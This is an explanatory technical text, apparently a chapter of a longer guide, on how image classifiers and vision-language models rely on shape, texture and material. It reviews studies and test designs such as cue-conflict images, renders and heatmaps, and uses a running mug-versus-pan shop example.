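Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in texture bias and rely mostly on local shape. Better training reduces that reliance. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, had very similar results to ViT, a transformer, which compares all parts of an image with each other. The type of network therefore doesn't explain much here.

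The comparison between texture and local shape is uneven because the filter left about half of the texture, whereas the shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A filter that removed four fifths of the texture might have done much more damage. Shuffling also adds straight lines where the squares meet. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues copied only these lines onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54%, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. About half of the drop therefore occurred without any rearrangement, though the lines also interrupt some of the object's edges. ConvNeXtV2 reached 91% with the lines but 35% with the shuffle, so rearranging the squares also does harm.

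The choice of categories also affects the result. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing half the texture reduced performance nearly twice as much as it did with 16 broad categories, probably because many of the 1,000 classes differ in fine detail. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls, for which the network relied unusually little on local shape.

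Much of the remaining dispute is about what to call the features a network finds in a small patch. Geirhos and colleagues count any repeating pattern as texture, even one made of small shapes such as bottles. Burgert and colleagues restrict the word to fine surface detail and repetition, and call a bottle's outline within the pattern local shape. Neither study shows a standard ResNet-50 relying mainly on an object's overall outline, and the network kept 83% of its accuracy when the outline was scrambled into nine squares. In the shop's case, such a network might recognise a mug by its handle, wherever the handle appears, and a handle is a better sign of a mug than its glaze.

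### Photographs, medical images and satellite pictures

Suppression needs no images with contradictory content, so it also works where nobody could sensibly combine the outline of one class with the texture of another. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five data sets from each of three fields. Since the data sets have different numbers of classes, they corrected the scores for guessing:

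relative accuracy = (accuracy after suppression − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

In the shop, chance is 50%, so a fall from 95% to 92% leaves 42/45, or 93%.

With ordinary photographs, breaking up local shape hurt performance the most, while removing texture or colour had little effect. Results varied more for medical images. Removing colour caused a large drop in performance on most of the medical sets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Removing texture did moderate harm on tissue scans and blood cells, but little on images of retinas or skin. The networks relied on texture more for aerial and satellite images than for the other two types, and also relied noticeably on colour. Many classes in these images, such as farmland and residential areas, are defined more by surface patterns than by an outline.

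These differences suggest that convolutional networks don't all share one bias. Relying on texture isn't necessarily a fault either, since texture may be part of what defines farmland. When the same networks were pretrained on ImageNet, those for satellite pictures lost up to 20% less accuracy without texture or colour, so pretraining also affects the result.

### Testing each cue by itself

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises both the images and the scoring of the cue-conflict test. With this scoring, a model that gives the shape answer for 8% of the images and the texture answer for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that gives them for 80% and 20%, even though the first model gives neither answer for 90% of the images.

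Hermann and colleagues' results include a real case. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated, and its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for the supervised network. But it gave shape answers for only 14.2% of the images, compared with the supervised network's 13.5%. Most of the difference in shape bias came from its lower rate of texture answers, which was 29.8% compared with 48.2%. The rotation-trained network was much worse at recognising textures and only slightly better at recognising shapes.

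Another objection is that an ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 labels, but the usual scoring considers only the test's own categories. If the network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test with no rabbit category records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that the effect of this restriction varies between networks. When all labels are allowed, ResNet-50's shape bias falls from 22% to just under 20%, but the shape bias of a network trained to resist strong adversarial changes (small alterations designed to cause mistakes) rises from 74% to 90%.

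They also asked people to identify the cues. On the old images, people named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. They often disagreed about the textures, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. This casts doubt on part of the original comparison with people, in which Geirhos and colleagues told ten participants to ignore shape and answer by texture. The participants still mostly chose shape, which suggested a deep preference, but they may not have recognised many of the textures.

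Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images, each showing only one cue. Ten categories with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, appear as white contours on black. Software makes these by finding the object, blurring its surface and tracing the remaining edges. Ten categories with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and cheetahs, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object, without its outline. People agreed much better on these images than on the old ones, with a kappa of 0.80 for texture and 0.98 for shape. The comparison somewhat favours the new set, because people judged its cues separately but had to name both cues in each old image.

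The score uses the position of the right label in the network's full ranking of answers:

sensitivity = average of 1 / rank

A correct label scores 1 if the network ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Each network gets one score for shape and one for texture, and its shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of the two.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference | Shape bias in the old test |
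|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, usual training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on restyled images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% | 37% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% | 74% |

BagNet-9, which uses patches 9 pixels wide, does badly on contours, as expected. The adversarially trained network recognises contours less well than an ordinary ResNet-50, even though it ranks far above the others for shape on the old test.

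To validate their test, REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues compared five families of training methods with an ordinary ResNet-50. They expected four families to strengthen the preference for shape and the fifth, adversarial training, to leave it unchanged. REFINED-BIAS gave the expected result for all five. The old test did so only for the family that distorts textures. It showed no significant change for two of the others, a shift towards texture for one that mixes images, and a strong shift towards shape for adversarial training.

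That check depends on the expectations being right. Adversarial training might make a network follow shape when the cues disagree, without improving its recognition of either cue alone. REFINED-BIAS could not detect that, because none of its images contains a conflict. Its shape and texture scores also come from different objects, so a preference of 50% means that the network recognises hourglasses by their contours about as well as strawberries by their surface. It doesn't show which cue the network would follow on an hourglass with the surface of a strawberry. The white contours on black are also unfamiliar to the networks, a problem that Geirhos and colleagues had tried to avoid. Kim and colleagues reply that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks still identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures correctly.

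The sensitivity scores are more useful for comparing networks. Among ResNet-50s with different training, those more accurate on ImageNet tended to have higher scores for both cues. The ratio can't show this, because raising one cue's share lowers the other's. Across different convolutional networks, shape sensitivity rose with the size of the image area that a unit can respond to, and texture sensitivity fell. Kim and colleagues note that this correlation does not establish the cause.

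### Vision-language models

A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model so users can ask it questions about a picture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested models including GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, Qwen-VL Max and several versions of LLaVA on the original cue-conflict images. When asked to choose among the 16 categories, the models had shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8%. When asked for a short description instead, most stayed in about the same range, but one outlier fell to 38.2%. GPT-4V stood out for its strong texture bias and unusual accuracy.

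Most of these models relied more on shape than on texture, though they relied on shape less than people do. Much of this bias seems to come from the image encoder, since CLIP's encoder, which many of them use, has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. Adding a language model had no consistent effect on shape bias on these images. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 models with their own encoders and found a significant difference in shape bias in only four. It was higher than the encoder's in LLaVA v1.5 13B and InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, and lower in LLaVA-NeXT 34B and Emu2-Chat.

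Changing the prompt alone moved the shape bias down to 49% or up to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Steering towards texture was often easier than steering towards shape. A shop that used such a model could prompt it to ignore material, but would still need to test the result on metal mugs.

Most newer measurements are of encoders. Of all the networks in Burgert and colleagues' 2025 suppression test, CLIP ViT came closest to people, keeping 76% of its accuracy when local shape was suppressed. In 2026 Kim and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and found a significant preference for shape in all of them, whereas the old test gave no clear result. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compared ordinary image encoders with encoders guided by language during training. On a conflict set made from TinyImageNet, the ordinary encoders mostly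 followed texture and the guided ones shifted markedly towards shape. Three kinds of test agree, so it is fairly likely that training with language encourages the use of shape. The reason is unclear, because CLIP also had far more training pictures than an ImageNet network, and these may matter as much as the captions. The generative models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested are several generations old, so their figures may not apply to current ones.

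A vision-language model can also take a cue from words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested six models on objects with an unusual colour, where the image conflicts with what the object's name suggests. On clear images, the models' answers matched the colour shown 64% to 79% of the time. Naming an object that has a typical colour lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.04 to 0.09, which was enough to cause some errors.

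### Choosing a test

If the shop expects steel mugs, it needs a conflict test, because neither of the other methods can show what the classifier will do when the material is misleading. The best classifier for the shop's training photographs does about equally well with either cue alone, so its preference score would be almost even, but it still gets every metal mug wrong. For the same reason, ResNet-50's even score on REFINED-BIAS does not refute its strong preference for texture in the cue-conflict test.

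Most of the criticism concerns images made by style transfer and the use of a single ratio, and a developer can avoid both. Photographs of real metal mugs contain a conflict without style transfer. Before using artificial images, the developer should check that people and the classifier can recognise each cue separately, and that one cue doesn't fill the background while the other occupies a small area. The developer should allow every label and report shape, texture and other answers as shares of all images. If the only labels are mug and pan, there are no other answers, so accuracy on the conflict examples gives the whole result.

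Even then, a preference for one cue may be reasonable if that cue is clearer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* deals with this by measuring each model's errors with one cue at a time and calculating how much weight an ideal observer would give to each. For two independent estimates of a quantity, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the ideal weight on the first is

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

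If the typical errors are 0.05 for the image and 0.10 for the text, the image should get 80% of the weight, because numerical estimates should be weighted by their inverse squared errors. A model that weights the two cues equally relies too much on the text. The same principle works for categories, with log-odds in place of the inverse squared errors.

A suppression test is the better choice when the cue will weaken in use rather than mislead. A shop that plans to install black-and-white cameras should test on greyscale photographs, and one with blurry cameras should test on blurred ones. Suppression is also practical in medicine, where a convincing conflict image may be impossible to make. The developer should try several strengths of alteration and report how much of each cue was removed, since a small drop in performance may only mean the alteration was mild.

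Testing each cue by itself helps decide what to repair. If the classifier recognises mugs from their contours but labels metal mugs as pans, it has learned something about shape but gives it too little weight. If it can't recognise the contours, it may never have learned the shape, or the drawings may be too unlike its training photographs. Training a new head on balanced photographs, as in the check for autoencoders, can help distinguish these explanations.

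## Changing the material and nothing else

To test how its classifier handles steel mugs, the shop needs pictures of ceramic mugs, metal mugs, ceramic pans and metal pans. The four groups should match in everything except material and category. If the steel mugs also have thinner rims than the ceramic ones, or appear mostly at campsites, the shop can't tell whether a mistake came from the steel, the rim or the campsite.

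### Material and texture

Texture is the pattern on a surface, such as fur or wood grain. Material is what an object is made of, and it affects gloss, transparency and colour as well as texture. A glazed ceramic mug and a polished steel one may have no surface pattern, yet people easily tell them apart.

Schmid, Barla and Doerschner (2023), in *Material category of visual objects computed from specular image structure*, tested how much people can tell from reflections. They rendered 270 pictures of an object with a uniform surface in 3D software, varying only its colour and the way it reflected light. Fifteen people described what they thought the object was made of, using more than 200 terms, including porcelain, gold, chocolate, rubber and velvet. In a second experiment, 80 people sorted 924 such pictures into 18 materials. In a statistical analysis, it took 12 separate dimensions to account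 for 80% of the variation that the materials shared, so the reflections conveyed much more than how shiny the object was. Colour also helps, as Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2022) found in *Crystal or jelly?*, where people disagreed more about translucent objects in greyscale photographs than in colour ones.

A narrow set of pictures can make one cue seem sufficient. *Peripheral material perception* gives the example of a collection whose samples all lie flat under the same light. Someone who used only those samples might conclude that texture is enough to identify a material, but a description of texture may not capture glass once the lighting varies.

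Painting a brushed-metal pattern onto a picture of a ceramic mug is not enough to make it look like steel, because real steel also reflects the room. Changing the material therefore changes many pixels, but the object's shape, position, surroundings and lighting must stay the same. The shop should also check that the new material looks right. *AppCon-Bench* (2026), a test of how people and vision-language models perceive materials, includes suitable questions about whether two objects are made of the same material and which looks glossier or more metallic.

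No test covers every unusual material. *Core dimensions of human material perception* collected pictures of 200 materials, from algae to zinc. The shop can limit its test to the materials it expects to stock.

### Photographs of real objects

Photographs of real steel mugs are certain to be realistic, but objects made of rare materials often differ from the usual ones in other ways too. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025), in *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, asked eight vision-language models to describe ten real tools and ten objects 3D-printed in plastic. They scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches a human description. Qwen 2.5 VL's score fell from 1.43 on the real tools to 0.60 on the printed objects, and BLIP-2's fell from 0.94 to 0.13. Another model described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling.

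Material may have caused part of the drop, but the types of object and their colours also changed. Six of the ten printed objects were nuts and bolts, and the real set had none. The human descriptions also mentioned material and colour, as in "plastic green hammer", so a model that answered "hammer" would lose points despite naming the object correctly. The sample was also very small, and Qwen's scores varied so much between objects that the difference of 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.62 and could be due to chance. BLIP-2's drop is about three standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

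As a control with real photographs, the shop pairs each steel mug with a ceramic one of about the same size and form, and photographs both in the same spot with the same camera and light. To check the match, it can reduce the photographs to black silhouettes and ask people to guess the material. If they guess better than chance, the steel mugs also differ from the ceramic ones in form.

People also have to name the object in each photograph without seeing its label. If they call some steel mugs "beakers", a classifier's mistakes on those mugs are weak evidence of a shortcut. Pictures from any other source need the same check.

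### Rendered objects with exchanged surfaces

With a 3D model, the shop can draw the same mug from the same angle in the same light, first in ceramic and then in steel. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, built a tool for such tests and tried it on ResNet-18. They covered each of eight objects, including a mug and a teapot, with each of seven animal skins. On pictures that the network had classified correctly with the original surface, accuracy fell by 90–95% with every skin. The network's answers usually matched the skin better than the object. An exception was the pitcher, which the network mostly called a vase, perhaps because vases in the training photographs have so many different surfaces.

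This confirms on solid objects what the cue-conflict images had shown, but it tests texture more than material, because zebra stripes on a mug are evidence for "zebra" while steel is not evidence for any animal. The choice of pictures also exaggerates the drop. Suppose a network recognises a mug in 60% of pictures in either material, and chance alone determines which ones. If we keep only the ceramic pictures it got right, its accuracy is 100% on those and still 60% on their steel partners, a 40-point drop that the steel did not cause. This matters most for objects that the network rarely recognised before the change. ResNet-18 was right on only 13.4% of renders of the mug, even in simple poses on a white background, compared with 42.0% of real photographs of mugs.

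The shop should first measure accuracy on the ceramic renders, keep the failures in, and replace any 3D model that the classifier can't recognise in its usual material. It should also render the same 3D models in a different ceramic glaze. If accuracy falls as much with the new glaze as with steel, steel isn't the reason for the drop.

The drop in a classifier's accuracy from photographs to renders doesn't isolate the effect of material. *PUG* (2023) includes 88,328 renders that vary one factor at a time, such as the surface, the background or the angle. A ResNet-50 that scored 81.5% on ImageNet photographs scored 27.0% when the surface varied. But it scored only 38.1% when the camera moved around the object, so most of the gap probably comes from the 3D objects or the rendering. Across all 11 models, accuracy with varied surfaces ranged from 23.4% to 42.9%.

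Leclerc and colleagues also checked their renders against real scenes. For each object, they chose five renders that the network classified correctly and five that it misclassified, then recreated the scenes in a real room. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the real scene or wrong on both. Agreement tended to be lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill. Metal mugs are the group the shop most wants to test, so it should recreate some of those renders with real mugs.

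An object's contents can also change the result. Leclerc and colleagues filled the rendered mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and the network gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. If the ceramic mugs contain coffee and the steel ones are empty, the test measures the effect of both differences. Most objects also combine several materials. *MatPredict* (2025) renders the same household objects in many materials but applies one uniform material to the whole object each time, which it lists as a limitation. Rendering a metal pan with a plastic handle in ceramic this way would make the handle ceramic too.

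### Matching shapes across materials

Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, used renders to test whether a model can recognise a shape in a new material without having to name the shape. Each question shows four panels, and the model must pick which of the last three contains the same 3D shape as the first. Each test had 500 questions, and guessing gives 33% accuracy.

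| | Rotated, same material | Same angle, new material | Rotated, new material | New background as well | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 93% | 98% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 93% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Qwen2 VL 72B | 84% | 93% | 79% | 75% | 70% |
| People | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 100% |

A new angle lowered these models' scores more than a new material did. When the object was also rotated, changing its material lowered the scores by another two to five points. Each of those differences has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller ones could be chance, but the scores fell for all four models.

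Eppel and colleagues also compared pictures directly by the similarity of their CLIP representations. On rotated objects, accuracy fell from 79% to 67% when the material changed. A small network trained to extract shape from the same representations scored 83% and 84%, so the representations still held much of the shape information, but the direct comparison did not use it.

The last column comes from a set of 130 photographs. Eppel and colleagues varied the material of real objects by coating them with sand, spices or paint, wrapping them in paper, or casting the same shape in different substances. This is a cheap way to get matched pairs, although a thick coating may blur fine details. The angle and background also changed in these photographs, so they can't isolate the effect of material.

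The results are encouraging for vision-language models, but the shop's question remains unanswered because a model might match a steel mug to a ceramic one and still call the steel one a pan. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Edited photographs

An image editor can turn the ceramic mug in a photograph into a steel one, but it may also change the handle or leave faint traces all over the picture that affect the classifier. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) controls for such traces well by passing the ordinary pictures through the same image model with an instruction to reproduce the scene, so the ordinary and edited pictures both carry the model's traces. The shop could have its editor redraw each ceramic mug in ceramic as well as in steel.

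In the paper, 88.9% of colour edits and 90.2% of shape edits were accepted, but only 36.4% of edits to the number of objects were. Material edits are probably closer to colour edits, though the reflections also have to be right. When the shop rejects an edited image, it should also drop that image's ordinary partner before running the classifier.

### Images generated from a prompt

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, generated test images from scratch with Stable Diffusion, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. The prompts for the material test read "a [category] made of [material]", for example "a backpack made of leather", and combined 113 categories with 32 materials. One similar set varied the texture instead, and another varied the background.

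The image-and-text model CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised 93.75% of the objects in the whole pool of material images, compared with 74.64% in ordinary ImageNet photographs. Unusual materials therefore seem to have caused it little trouble. If at least half of the pool showed a material unusual for its object, the model's accuracy on those images was at least 87.5%, even if every error fell among them. But this assumes that the images matched their prompts. *PUG* warns that image generators often ignore part of a prompt, so a "mug made of steel" might come out in ceramic.

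Zhang and colleagues made the test harder by keeping only images that four models all misclassified: three versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14 itself, and a ResNet-50. Other models also did badly on the 573 material images that remained after people removed faulty ones.

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | Selected material images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 67.66% | 13.44% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14% | 17.63% |
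| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 29.32% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 36.28% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08% | 67.08% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 72.50% |

The last three models had an easier task because they chose between only two answers, the right category and the wrong category that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so LLaVA did worse than chance.

These scores can't measure reliance on material, because Zhang and colleagues selected images that models got wrong. CLIP ViT-L/14 went from 93.75% on the pool to 0% on the selected images because it helped to select them. Other models tend to fail on the same images, whether the cause is the material or something else, such as a mug that is cropped, tiny or badly drawn. As a control, Zhang and colleagues selected ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 67.95% to 11.09%, although nobody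 had changed any material. That is lower than its 21.9% on all the ImageNet-D images together.

The selected images are still useful as examples of mistakes. Measuring reliance would require the unfiltered pool, divided by whether each object's material is usual or unusual.

The human check also had gaps. About ten workers judged each image, and 679 qualified workers took part, with 91.09% agreement. They answered two yes-or-no questions: whether they could recognise the intended object, which was named in the question, and whether the pictured object could be used as one. Someone who has just read "chair" may well say yes to a strange wooden object that they might have called a stool if asked what it was. Neither question was about the material. The shop should ask people what the object is and what it is made of, without suggesting an answer, and keep or reject each image on those answers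 alone.

Generated images also don't come in matched pairs, because a second prompt usually produces a different mug in a different place. The shop can generate many images for each group and use the silhouette check to see whether the mugs' shapes differ by material.

### Reading the four cells

The results fit into a table with one cell for each group. The first model below follows the material rule, the second follows the shape rule, and the third uses both cues.

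| Accuracy | Ceramic mugs | Metal mugs | Ceramic pans | Metal pans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses material | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Uses shape | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Uses both | 99% | 60% | 60% | 99% |

In statistics, the *main effect* of a factor is the average difference it makes, and an *interaction* means that the effect of one factor depends on another. The main effect of material on accuracy is zero for all three models. Even the material rule is right on half of the ceramic objects and half of the metal ones, so comparing accuracy on metal with accuracy on ceramic would not expose it. The reliance on material appears in the interaction:

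(ceramic mugs + metal pans) / 2 − (metal mugs + ceramic pans) / 2

This gives 100 points for the first model, 0 for the second and 39 for the third.

The results are easier to read if the shop records how often the model answers "mug", whether or not that is correct.

| "Mug" answers | Ceramic mugs | Metal mugs | Ceramic pans | Metal pans | Effect of material | Effect of shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
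| Uses material | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Uses shape | 92% | 92% | 8% | 8% | 0 | 84 |
| Uses both | 99% | 60% | 40% | 1% | 39 | 59 |

The interaction between object and material in accuracy becomes a main effect of material when the outcome is the share of "mug" answers. For the third model, changing the material from metal to ceramic raises that share by 39 percentage points, and changing the object from a pan to a mug raises it by 59.

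The table shows why testing metal mugs alone is not enough. Suppose a fourth model uses only shape, but reflections make metal objects harder to see, so it is right on 92% of ceramic objects and 80% of metal ones. Its accuracy is 12 points lower on metal than on ceramic for both mugs and pans, even though metal is the usual material for pans. A test on mugs alone would show only the first drop, which looks like a shortcut. The model answers "mug" for 92% of ceramic mugs, 80% of metal mugs, 8% of ceramic pans and 20% of metal pans. The effect of material is zero, because metal lowers the figure for mugs and raises it for pans by the same amount. The interaction formula gives 12 points, which is half the difference between the effect of shape for ceramic objects (84 points) and for metal ones (60). Shape therefore separates the categories less well when the objects are metal. The remedy would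 be better lighting or more pictures of both metal mugs and metal pans.

A shape effect of zero doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing about shape, because the best classifier for the shop's training photographs would get the same row of results as the material rule.

### How uncertain a cell is

If a model is right on a share p of n independent pictures, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

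and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With 100 pictures and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 points and the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. At 92% accuracy it extends about 5 points either way. The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. A model that gets all 100 pictures right would have an interval of zero width, although a model with a true error rate of 3% would manage that about once in twenty tests.

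A difference between two cells is less certain than either of them. At 50% accuracy with 100 pictures each, its interval extends about 14 points either way. The effect of material is more precise because it uses all four cells:

standard error of the effect = ½ × √(sum of the four squared standard errors)

This gives 39 ± 7 points for the model that uses both cues and 0 ± 5 points for the shape rule. The shape rule's interval is wide enough that a test of this size could miss a weak reliance on material. Halving the intervals requires four times as many pictures.

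Matched pairs can narrow the interval for the difference in accuracy between materials, because a picture that is hard in ceramic is often hard in steel too. Suppose a model is right on half of 100 mugs in each material, and only 20 of the mugs are classified correctly in one material but not the other. The interval then extends about 9 points on either side of the estimate, instead of the 14 points expected if the two sets of pictures were unmatched.

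All these figures assume that each picture is a separate piece of evidence. Ten photographs of the same mug are not, since a classifier that misjudges its handle once will probably do so again. If each object appears in m pictures and the results for those pictures have a correlation of r, then n pictures are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With ten mugs, ten photographs of each and r = 0.5 (an invented figure), 100 pictures are worth about 18, and the interval at 50% accuracy extends 23 points either way. Thousands of renders of one 3D mug would measure the classifier's accuracy on that mug very precisely, but would say little about other mugs.

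## Finding a cue that nobody suspected

The shop photographs metal mugs because somebody thought of material as a possible cue, but its classifier might also depend on a price sticker or a shadow that nobody has noticed. The search for such cues has to start without a guess about what they are.

### The horse Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, found no trickery, and nobody was in fact signalling to the horse on purpose.

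The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioners knew. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Neither man knew the sum. They then repeated each test with both men knowing the answer. By Pfungst's count, quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020), Hans was right in 29 of 31 tests when the questioners knew the answer and in 3 of 31 when they didn't. Pfungst also used blinkers. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he couldn't. The horse was reacting to small, unconscious movements. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* mentions head jerks and changes in body orientation. Questioners grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it.

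Pfungst could design the whispering test without knowing about these movements, because he only had to make sure that nobody present could give the answer away. The shop can also test for an unknown cue, but by hiding the object and keeping everything else. It would cover the object in every photograph with a grey rectangle, train a new classifier on what remains, and test it on 200 photographs set aside beforehand. Guessing would give 50%, plus or minus about 7 points. A score of 70% would show that the backgrounds contain a cue, but not which cue it is or whether the original classifier uses it. The rectangle must have the same size and position in every picture, or its outline would distinguish mugs from pans. The test can't show whether material is a cue, because the rectangle hides the object's material along with its shape.

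### Tracing an answer back to the pixels

A heatmap marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to a classifier's answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The method starts with the score for the chosen answer and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. If a unit j has relevance R_j, an earlier unit i receives

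R_i = Σ (z_ij / total input to j) × R_j, summed over the units j that i feeds into

where z_ij is the amount that i contributed to j. Suppose a unit with relevance 3 got two thirds of its input from one earlier unit and one third from another. It passes 2 to the first and 1 to the other. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score.

Lapuschkin and colleagues made heatmaps for two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very well. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but many of the Fisher vector model's highlighted a tag naming the photograph's source, which is the watermark in the classic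 Clever Hans case. Nobody had noticed that these tags were more common on horse pictures than on others.

The heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, so the researchers tested this directly. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened that model's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

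Nobody can examine thousands of heatmaps with equal care, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. It computes a heatmap for every picture in a category and shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size. It then links similar heatmaps into a network and calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the links. If the heatmaps fell into four groups with no links between them, four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would be clearly larger. In practice the groups are never quite separate, so the analyst estimates their number by looking for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, then examines a few pictures from each group.

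For horses, this produced four groups. The Fisher vector model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the other two. The tag produced two groups because it appeared in both upright and wide pictures, and it probably ended up in a different place in each once the heatmaps had the same shape.

The analysis also found a fault in the deep network, whose horse heatmaps had looked sound. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the kind of padding strongly affected its answers. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this.

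SpRAy works best for cues that appear in the same place across images. A sticker in the corner of the shop's mug photographs would produce a clear group, but a maker's stamp that moves around with the mug might not. Someone also has to judge whether each group reflects a fault, which is less obvious for hurdles than for a source tag because hurdles are related to horses.

### Why heatmaps miss material

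Material is harder to find this way because it occupies the same pixels as the object. The best classifier for the shop's training photographs gives a ceramic mug a score of 5.39, of which 2.94 comes from material and 2.44 from shape. LRP would distribute both amounts over the mug's pixels, so the heatmap would show only their sum. A classifier that relied on material alone would also produce a heatmap that highlights the mug. Its relevance might fall more on the smooth wall than on the handle, but that would be only weak evidence of reliance on material, because the wall's shading also conveys the mug's roundness.

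Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, where each of the ten digits had its own colour. The network scored 100% on the training set but 23% on a test set in which the colours no longer matched. In one test image, a zero had the colour that nines had in training, and the network classified it as a nine. The heatmap for that image correctly highlighted the zero, so someone who saw only the heatmap would have no reason to suspect colour.

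Removing parts of the picture has a related weakness. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, called tokens. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) deletes one token at a time and records how the answer changes. Kang found spurious cues in ImageNet this way, and also found that networks with the same architecture relied on such cues to very different degrees depending on how they had been trained. Deleting one token can remove a small piece of text in a corner, but if the cue is the ceramic of a mug that covers 60 tokens, the other 59 still show it.

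One can also look for signs of a shortcut during training, without locating the cue in the picture. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022) tracks how much information a network's representation contains about its input, and reports that this measure can help find when the network starts to rely on a shortcut. It could alert the shop to a problem, but it wouldn't identify the material.

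### Explanations in terms of properties

To identify material as the cause, an explanation has to treat material and shape as separate quantities. Stammer and colleagues built a classifier that makes this possible and tested it on CLEVR-Hans, their collection of rendered scenes with cubes, cylinders and spheres. The smaller version has three categories:

| Category | Defining objects | Correlated cue in training |
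|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

Each category has 3,000 training scenes, 750 validation scenes with the same cues, and 750 test scenes without them. In the test scenes, the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. The larger version has seven categories, and four of them have a correlated cue.

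The classifier has two parts. One, which the researchers trained in advance with labels for every object, turns the picture into a table that lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. The other assigns the category from this table. To explain an answer, they used integrated gradients, which measures the importance of each entry in the table:

importance of entry j = z_j × average of ∂(output)/∂z_j

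The average covers inputs along a straight line from an empty table to the actual one. For the shop's linear score, this gives 2.94 for material and 2.44 for shape.

The explanation also allows a person to correct the classifier. If the person marks which entries should matter (A = 1) and which shouldn't (A = 0), training can minimise

ordinary loss + λ × average of Σ (A_j − importance of entry j)²

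where λ sets how strongly the correction counts. For an instruction such as "ignore grey", A is 1 for the forbidden entry and 0 for the rest, and the extra term is

λ × Σ (A_j × ∂(Σ log y_k)/∂z_j)²

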